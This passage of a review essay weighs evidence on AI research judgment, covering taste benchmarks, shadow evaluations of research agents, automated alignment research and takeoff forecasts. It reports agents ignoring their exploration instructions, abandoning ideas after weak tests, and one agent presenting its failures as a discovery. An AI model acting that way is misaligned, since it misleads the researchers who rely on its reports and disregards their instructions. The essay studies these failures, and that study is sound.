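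Their larger claim is that individual reviewers are noisy, but a field's journals combine thousands of their judgments into a reliable signal. Their data only partly support this. Each pitch received about 21 ratings from junior researchers, which should have averaged out most of the individual noise, yet the majority was right only 40.8% of the time. The trained model did much better with the same text, so the missing methods and results can't fully explain the raters' errors. The junior researchers must have made some of the same mistakes, or the journals were rewarding something other than what readers consider a good idea. A model can learn which topics and theories a journal favors without learning whether or why they matter.

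Gong and colleagues reply that surface cues can't explain the result, because untrained models would then have found them too, but an untrained model has had no chance to learn which cues go with which tier. One test also suggests that some models relied on wording. When the pitches were cut down to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

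Judgment learned from older decisions was also less accurate on new articles. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles published after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent decisions. Its advantage over guessing was about a third smaller, although part of this may be due to its smaller training set. It also rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at top journals.

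### Ten researchers who barely agreed

Citations and journal decisions both concern finished papers, but researchers choose among proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship program, tests whether language models can tell which proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

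The table shows how often two researchers from different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals together, preferred the same one of two proposals. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering for confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement across all preferences fell slightly afterwards. The 68% comes from the 65 of 353 comparisons in which the researcher felt strongly. Among confident preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, a difference small enough to be chance. Confidence after a discussion does seem to be informative, unlike in Gong and colleagues' study, where confidence didn't indicate whether an expert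 was right.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, though this estimate often combines one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

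The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. With only 92 pairs, its margin of error is about 10 points either way.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which means it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A model that ignored this cue might therefore come much closer to the researchers.

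Baig and colleagues also tried teaching models with examples of the researchers' preferences. This helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that this was because they often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes.

### Noise, disagreement or a tie

Initial agreement of 53% seems to suggest that safety researchers have no shared judgment at all, but agreement is a harsh measure. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

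*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

When *a* = 0.53, *p* is about 0.62, and when *a* = 0.68, *p* is 0.80. Even someone who is right 62% of the time has useful judgment, and a majority of fifteen such people would be right more than 80% of the time. So if the disagreement is private noise, a laboratory could make good decisions by asking more people, and a model trained on their combined preferences could do better than any one of them.

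The formula doesn't help if the researchers really do disagree. One may expect a technique to work on future models while another does not, or one may care more about importance and the other about feasibility. Averaging their scores would then produce a compromise that nobody holds. Baig and colleagues transcribed the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
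|---|---|
| Different expectations about what will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About 44% of the disagreements were real differences of judgment, and at least 28% came from misreading or unclear text. People can clear up a misreading in a minute of conversation, but they need experiments to settle which technique will work. Disagreements about how to weigh importance against feasibility would remain whatever the experiments showed.

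The proposals may also have been too similar to rank. One model had written them all, and Baig and colleagues had filtered out the weak ones before anyone scored them. Consistent with this explanation, agreement among confident researchers rose from 68% to 83% when the scores were at least two points apart, though only 19 comparisons had a gap that large. But similarity may not have been the main problem, because researchers didn't agree more about proposals that answered different questions (64%, or 79% with the two-point gap). Those figures are probably somewhat too low, because they come from comparing scores by people who use the scale differently.

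All three explanations seem partly right. Asking the same researchers to score the same proposals again a month later would help separate them. If researchers contradicted their own earlier preferences nearly half the time, the cause would be noise or near-ties. If they were consistent but still disagreed with each other, the cause would be different tastes.

These results don't show whose preferences are correct. Safety researchers could agree with each other 77% of the time and still be wrong about what works, like the experts in Wen and colleagues' study. A model with better judgment than the safety researchers would lose marks on TASTE wherever it disagreed with them.

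### Proposals against the next year's papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) began by looking at what researchers went on to do, rather than asking for ratings. They had agents built on six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers that the same research communities published between January and August 2026.

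A language model summarized every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model checked whether a proposal matched a paper under each heading. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction *p* of human papers match another human paper under a heading, a match under that heading has weight −log₂ *p*. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers matched another on the problem and 4% on the approach, so a match on approach counts about two and a half times as much as a match on problem (4.6 against 1.8).

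Researchers rarely duplicate each other, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. On average, the agents' proposals reached 18% of that level for ideas and about 26% for the literature they cited. The agents often worked on the same topics as the papers and used the same general methods, but seldom arrived at the same specific approach. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals still left them below the human level. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since the researchers who wrote the 2026 papers could also learn from work published that year and from their own early experiments.

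A proposal that matches no paper could be a good idea that everyone missed. To check, Zhong and colleagues gave 11 reviewers a mix of proposals and real papers without saying which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the papers' chance of success at 71, proposals that matched a paper at 54 and those that matched none at 47. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

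This is reasonable evidence, but the reviewers labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, and this suspicion may have lowered the scores they gave. They were also predicting whether the proposals would succeed, and nobody ran the proposals to test those predictions.

The same study gives good evidence that matching the community is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the most human ideas, yet the reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the 49.5 for real papers. A program trained to maximize its IdeaTaste score might learn to write the obvious next paper. Zhong and colleagues also cite other studies in which language models disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound. These findings are a further reason to discount the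 win rates of Tong's idea generator.

### Popular and worth pursuing

Khosrowi objects to all such systems on the grounds that an idea isn't necessarily worth pursuing just because researchers are likely to pursue or cite it. Funding, hype, publication bias and personal connections all affect which research people do, so a program that predicts research accurately must also learn to predict their effects. Turning its predictions into recommendations treats what usually happens as what should happen. Khosrowi argues that developers need an independent standard of what is worth pursuing, and that they have not supplied one.

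A recommendation can also bring about the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 teams are split evenly between two equally promising directions, A and B, and each team publishes one paper a year. A trained judge rates A slightly higher for no good reason, and half of B's teams switch. The next year, teams publish 75 papers on A and 25 on B, each citing ten of the previous year's papers on the same direction. The 50 earlier papers on A now average 15 citations, and the 50 on B average 5. The judge's prediction came true only because teams followed it. An A paper and a B paper with these counts would pass Tong and colleagues' thresholds for a training pair, so the next judge could learn the same preference with more confidence.

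Khosrowi worries that such systems would draw researchers into work that isn't worth doing and keep them from good work they would otherwise have done. Testing a system's accuracy on past papers can't reveal this harm, because the system didn't influence those papers. Once researchers use the system, its accuracy becomes ambiguous, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. He thinks measuring the effect may require controlled experiments. For instance, a funding agency could give the recommendations to a random half of its research groups and compare what the two halves discover.

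The reply is that approval over many years carries information. Tong and colleagues appeal to David Hume, who thought that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Scientists also often build on the papers they cite, and a method that fails for everyone who tries it should eventually drop out of use. For example, anyone who trained one of Shazeer's gated networks could see whether its scores improved, even without knowing why.

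This reply is convincing when users find out whether something works, but much less so when they don't. For example, researchers were right to adopt batch normalization, which they could test on their own networks. But they also accepted its inventors' explanation of why it worked, which few of them needed to test and which was probably wrong. A judge trained on uptake would have learned to approve of both the method and the explanation.

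Long-run approval of an unpopular idea also depends on someone working on it while it is unpopular. A judge trained on citations from the years when, by LeCun's account, researchers had abandoned neural networks would probably have rated them poorly. Later citations reversed that mistaken judgment, but only because a few people had kept working on neural networks and produced results that others could cite. If every funder had followed the judge's ratings, those results might not have existed. Averaging more opinions would not have helped, because averaging removes errors that people make independently but not the ones they share.

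It is therefore safer to use a trained judge as one adviser among several than as the gatekeeper for a whole field. Models trained on experimental results avoid part of the problem, because a method's benchmark score doesn't depend on how many people believe in it, but they need a benchmark. For choosing problems, researchers could at least test whether a judge has learned more than fashion. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get few citations at first and become influential much later. Researchers could train a judge only on citations up to 2010, then have it compare pairs of papers from that year in which one had more citations after two years and the other had more after fifteen. If the judge usually chose the early leader, it would have learned what was popular at the time. If it consistently chose the later one, that would be good evidence of taste.

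## Agents given open research questions

Most research projects have no score to show which experiment was worth running. Researchers must decide what would count as an answer, notice when an approach has failed, and judge when the work is good enough to publish. Even in the TasteVal runs without a visible score, the models knew that a hidden one existed. In 2026, a group based mainly at Princeton gave agents research questions that had no score at all.

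### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

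They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The second's was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when new data make a model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly. This model makes predictions from tables, such as patient records. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a 24-hour extension, plus $3,000 for calls to the model and separate credit for GPUs.

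The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on detectors 1 out of 6. Engineering was not the problem, since the agents repaired crashed GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault that people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The authors also liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early approaches.

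### Good ideas dropped after weak tests

The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results, and never tried the others. It had aimed to show that the traits it trained would carry over to untrained behavior, but dropped this claim after an early test found no effect. The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model gives a detector no advantage.

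These early tests used small sets of data that the agents had picked by hand or generated artificially, and finding nothing in a small test means little. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of working, and the test would detect a real effect 30% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the idea works is still

(0.3 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 24%

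A larger test that detects a real effect 90% of the time would lower the chance that a rejected idea actually works to about 4%. The agents ran small tests but dropped ideas as readily as if the tests had been large. They also started with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting.

Artificial data also misled the detector agent in the other direction. The agent proposed its own detector, which scored 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real changes.

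The agents could send drafts to several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished PDF and never recommended acceptance. They responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. During the extension, the personality agent tried a new method in a nine-hour test on three GPUs and reported that it failed, but neither agent started over. The personality agent used just over a third of its $3,000 and the detector agent about 41%, although both could check their spending at any time.

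### Two cases, and a third run

The surveyed collaborators' median guess was that agents could write an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions. At that rate, agents given two questions would fail on both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so the two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. The logs are better evidence of why they fail, since the same mistakes appear in both runs.

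The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The AI reviewer that saw only the PDF raised many of the same objections, which makes prejudice a less likely explanation. But it rejected every draft it saw, so nobody knows whether it would have recognized a good one. Several members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that this could have influenced the study and says the team would like people who disagree to join it in future.

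No person attempted either question under the same six-day deadline. The original authors took much longer and used far more GPU time, so the deadline may explain some of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than the number of them. This defense is reasonable, but a human attempt under the same limits would have been stronger evidence.

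To check whether the model or its software was to blame, they repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It found and used a real data set that had changed over time, but its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing new.

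Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports a much larger test, with blind comparisons, in which 936 agents each led a study over 12 weeks. The agents chose their own hypotheses within broad themes that people had set. Their papers scored higher than recent human preprints on rigor and clarity, but lower on novelty and significance. About 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. The comparison somewhat favors people, because researchers usually release only the work they think is worth releasing, while the agents published all 936 studies. Language models also supplied at least some of the ratings. The agents often overstated negative findings, as the detector agent had.

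### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models. These included deceiving users, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

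Five agents worked in parallel on each behavior. An agent proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. It could also see the other agents' results and reuse their code. Each behavior had three to five benchmarks, and the score began with how much of the possible improvement the method achieved on each:

closed fraction = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

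A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is 0 if a method fails to improve on any one of them. Closing 0.5 of the gap on each of three benchmarks gives 0.5, but closing 0.9 on two and nothing on the third gives 0. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

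| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Time | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
| Feedback | Written AI reviews | A score for each method |
| Judge of the final result | The original authors | Benchmarks and automated audits |
| Outcome | Two rejections | Improvement on all ten behaviors |

The agents' top-ranked methods also improved all ten behaviors on benchmarks the agents had never seen, so the methods were not merely fitted to the scoring program. Like Karpathy's overnight agent, these agents could try many bad ideas because they could identify them from the score within an hour or so.

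Anthropic has also used "open-ended" for a project that had a score. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes agents that studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

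### The best of 150 against the best of four

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

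The difference in the number of attempts could explain the result almost by itself. Each behavior had about four human ideas. If the agents' ideas were typically no better than the researchers', and every method were equally likely to be the best, an agent's method would come first on a given behavior about 97% of the time (150/154), and agents would win on all seven behaviors more than 80% of the time.

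The rules also disadvantaged anyone with a single attempt. On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. A researcher who learned that her method had slightly damaged the model's arithmetic could have trained the model more gently and tried again, as the agents did repeatedly.

Another test in the study gives better evidence on whether the agents needed human judgment. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups used the same score and did about equally well. This suggests that where the search starts matters little when trials take few resources and the score is a good guide. It does not show that human ideas are worthless, because the agents could abandon a researcher's idea after giving it a fair trial, and all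 the runs drew on the same survey of published work.

The agents did not explore very widely. When the behavior was the tendency to agree with users, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, following a well-known paper. Across the ten behaviors, scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested whether models can make a single research decision better than a person did. It searched real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next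 step or the researcher's was better.

Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, won 64%. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about 8 points.

Anthropic chose these moments because its researchers had gone wrong, which made them easier to beat. The figures therefore don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, models won only about 20% of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, it would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of the researchers' decisions were detours (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50), and researchers who went wrong that often would get very little done.

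The judge knew whether the researcher's choice had worked, which may have exaggerated both results. When the choice had failed, for example, a different suggestion could look better than it was. The improvement from one model to the next is more trustworthy because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

It may also be easier to recognize someone else's wrong turn than one's own. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have asked a fresh copy of the model, with no knowledge of the failed attempts, to start again. They rarely did, though they often used fresh copies for other jobs.

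### How often people step in

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 6, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI researchers' daily work. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The figure leaves out failed tasks. It also does not measure judgment directly, since an intervention could mean rescuing the agent from a bad plan or just telling it where a file is.

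According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success rate without help on these tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, and from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures do not fit the simple explanation that agents can do the engineering but lack the judgment. A laboratory's own code is probably much harder to work with than the standard tools that the agents in the shadow evaluations used.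 High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, so these success rates mostly concern work that a person had already decided was worth doing.

People also supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

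### Judgment, persistence or instructions

Making agents keep going would probably not be enough, although an agent that stops with most of its money unspent does seem to lack persistence. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent all its money and still ran experiments that were too small. More reasoning helped somewhat. In pilot runs without it, the Opus 4.8 agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the authors.

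Missing instructions are also an unlikely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents how long to explore and how long the paper could be, and encouraged them to use the rest of their budgets. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them. However, the agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report that they had failed, which may have led the detector agent to present its failures as a discovery.

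The agents most likely lacked judgment, although the study's coauthors disagree about how to describe the problem. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into early conclusions. The agents could propose good ideas, and the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the coauthors later found. But the reviews listed hand-picked data alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated both as about equally important. An experienced researcher often knows at once which criticism is fatal, perhaps without being able to explain how.

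One way to test this would be to mark the most serious criticism in each AI review without suggesting a remedy. If the agents then redesigned their experiments, they would have lacked only a sense of which criticism mattered most, which a model might learn from a few thousand marked reviews. If they kept adding caveats instead, their problem would be the harder one of finding a new approach after the first one fails.

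Newer models may already do better. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 was nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and with models including Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not properly test Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. One OpenAI researcher told the company that he still judges ideas better than its agents do, but according to Infobae he had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

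More capable agents could also make poor judgment harder to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that both people and agents miss. The two rejected papers were easy to reject because they were badly written and reported mostly failures. An agent that wrote well and found a positive result in the same hand-picked data might have had its paper accepted.

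## How much judgment matters in a forecast of automated AI research

A laboratory could run thousands of copies of an automated researcher at once, so it might not matter much if each copy chose experiments less well than a good human researcher. Forecasters have to take a position on this because it affects how fast AI could improve once AI systems do most of the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a model with an explicit term for judgment.

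### After AI takes over the coding

The group's argument goes back to AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. In *Takeoff Forecast*, which sets out the reasoning behind the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided AI research into selecting experiments and implementing them. They expected AI to master implementation first because code is easier to check than a choice of experiment.

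Suppose AI does all the coding about 100 times faster, but training runs take as long as before and the laboratory has no more GPUs. If coding had taken up 40% of a project's time, eliminating it would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a larger speedup of about fivefold, because faster coding would also let a laboratory concentrate its GPUs on its best project, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they waste compute.

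After that, the laboratory has to learn more from each run. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that without better selection of experiments, research would "hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks", latency being the wait for results. They asked eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best instead of its median. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from selecting experiments. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* includes a larger guess, that the median employee is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland also guessed that AI could eventually select experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people. Their main reason, that they saw no sign of returns diminishing at the top of the human range,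 is weak support for such a large number.

By their own estimates, volume also plays a large role. They imagined AI researchers 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as a company's human staff, which amounts to 900 times as much labor. They estimated that the speed would make progress about 7 times faster and the numbers would multiply that by 3, for a total of 21 times. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher added only a factor of 2.5. However, part of the gain from numbers comes from better selection, since they expected the extra agents to design experiments more carefully, stop hopeless runs and think harder about what to try next.

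The factor of 7 is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their usual speed, but the six safety researchers who answered an informal poll gave a median of 60%. Using 60% would roughly double the factor to 14.

### A hundred times as many agents

With a fixed number of runs, the arithmetic is simple:

discoveries = runs × success rate

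With 50 runs and the earlier list of 1,000 candidates, the imaginary judge finds 3.3 successes on average. A hundred identical copies of her would also find 3.3, because they would produce the same shortlist. More agents help only if they raise the success rate or make each run use less compute.

| Who chooses | Runs | Success rate | Average discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 50 | 2% | 1.0 |
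| One judge | 50 | 6.7% | 3.3 |
| 100 identical copies of the judge | 50 | 6.7% | 3.3 |
| Majority of five judges with independent errors | 50 | 23% | 11.4 |
| One judge, runs at half the cost | 100 | 6.7% | 6.7 |
| Nobody, runs at a tenth of the cost | 500 | 2% | 10.0 |

Five judges who make independent mistakes can do much better than one judge with the same pass rates, so adding judges can make up for mediocre individual judgment. But copies of one model probably share most of their mistakes. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this by reducing their estimate for AI researchers by between a few percent and about three quarters.

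Extra agents can also propose more ideas. In the Gaussian model used earlier for forecasts, a judge whose predictions correlate with results at 0.7 gains 1.08 standard deviations by choosing the best of 10 ideas and about 2.27 by choosing the best of 1,000. Having 100 times as many ideas therefore roughly doubles this judge's gain, but a judge who can't predict results at all gains nothing from the extra ideas.

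Smaller experiments are a better substitute for judgment. In the last row of the table, agents with no judgment find three times as many successes with small runs as the judge does with full-size runs. But the results of small runs may not hold at full size. If only half do, the agents' ten discoveries become five, and the laboratory must use more compute to find out which five. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that automated coders would gain a factor of 1.2 to 2 from smaller experiments and a similar factor from wasting less compute.

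Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to growth models in which enough weak researchers equal one strong one. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI can do only a share α of research tasks, and people must do the rest. Even unlimited copies can then multiply research output by at most

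(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, AI that could do half the tasks would raise output at most 5.9 times. If choosing experiments were one of the tasks it couldn't do, more copies would not raise that limit.

Tadepalli's estimates suggest that the amount of AI labor is a more likely obstacle than AI's judgment. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, and in 80% of them the amount of AI labor that a given amount of compute supplies was a tighter constraint than the range of tasks AI can do. But Tadepalli measured capability by the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, which may be a poor guide to judgment. The estimates also leave out the compute that experiments use.

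### How the model represents judgment

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model that the group released that December. Its term for research judgment is "taste", which multiplies everything else:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

An AI with half the judgment of a human researcher can make up for it with twice the throughput. Throughput depends on both coding labor and compute for experiments, so it rises slowly when labor increases and compute stays fixed. At the model's median settings, with labor and compute weighted equally at the start, a hundredfold increase in coding labor raises throughput about 2.9 times, and a millionfold increase raises it about 13 times. More coding labor could therefore make up for judgment that is somewhat poor but not very poor.

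The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and one researcher in a thousand has a taste of about 3.7 or more. A laboratory's taste is the average over its researchers, with AI replacing anyone it surpasses. If five researchers have tastes of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.7, the laboratory's taste is 1.52. An AI with a taste of 1.0 replaces the two weakest and raises the average only to 1.64. An AI with a taste of 3.7 can replace everyone and raises it to 3.7. The laboratory's taste therefore improves slowly at first and much faster once AI overtakes the best researchers.

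AI taste grows as a power of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, then with hardware, coding and throughput fixed, taste grows as *S*^*m*, where *S* is software efficiency. Ideas also get harder to find as *S* rises, at a rate β. Once AI makes all the research decisions, software improves at

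(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* ∝ *S*^(*m* − β)

If *m* is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The group calls this a taste-only singularity because better taste speeds up progress without better coding or more compute. If β = 1 and *m* = 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If the first took six months, all later doublings combined would fit within about three and a half years, although in practice limits on taste would end the acceleration. With *m* = 0.8, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

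In this model, matching the best human judgment would give a laboratory a large one-time gain, but a taste-only singularity would also require AI taste to keep improving fast enough for progress to accelerate. In Oliver Sourbut's account, people build taste by observing experiments, which suggests that AI taste might improve more slowly if the number of experiments stayed fixed.

### TasteVal's rate in place of a guess

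Experts estimated the rate at which taste improves until Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that estimate with a rate they measured on TasteVal. They expressed the rate per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI uses to measure general capability. The last column below shows how much taste would grow over ten ECI points at each rate.

| Rate | ECI points per doubling of taste | Growth over ten points |
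|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's settings, August 2026 | about 8 | 2.4× |
| TasteVal since GPT-5.2 | 4.6 | 4.5× |
| Slow end of its 95% interval | 8.8 | 2.2× |
| TasteVal before GPT-5.2 | 15.7 | 1.6× |

In 10,000 simulations that kept Kokotajlo's other settings, the faster rate raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. The probability of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

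The forecast is clearly sensitive to this number, but TasteVal's measurement is not precise enough to show that Kokotajlo's guess of 8 points was wrong, since its interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8. The starting figure of 51% is also specific to Kokotajlo. Lifland's settings for the December 2025 model gave 38%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that for each ECI point, judgment improves as fast in frontier research as it does on TasteVal. This could be true even if AI is much worse at frontier research today. But the rates may differ, because TasteVal's tasks are much smaller than a leading laboratory's experiments and give clearer scores. Jaffe and Sherburn think judgment about parallel experiments may be improving even faster, which would make their rate too low. However, some of the recent acceleration in the compute multiplier may come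 from the experts' progress curves flattening, which the model would wrongly count as improving judgment.

They also assume that the rate since GPT-5.2 continues, and that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments. Suppose each skill contributes half of every doubling in taste when both improve equally fast. If skill at choosing problems didn't improve, taste would double every 9.2 ECI points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed. If that skill doubled just once every 31 points, taste would improve about as fast as he assumed. Slow progress in choosing problems would therefore remove most of the change in the forecast, but wouldn't necessarily make his original settings too optimistic.

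### The people who set directions

Averaging taste across researchers may undervalue the few people who decide what everyone else works on. In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers, three people with a taste of 3.7 contribute only about 1% of the total, even if they choose the direction of every major project.

If the best researcher in the five-person laboratory sets the direction for everyone, the laboratory's effective taste may already be close to 3.7, rather than 1.52. Adding an AI with a taste of 1.5 would raise the calculated average by 28%, to 1.94, but might improve the research very little. Progress would then speed up later than the model predicts, when AI surpassed the person in charge. The model's builders had planned to try another way of combining researchers' taste but ran out of time.

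### Whether labor can replace compute

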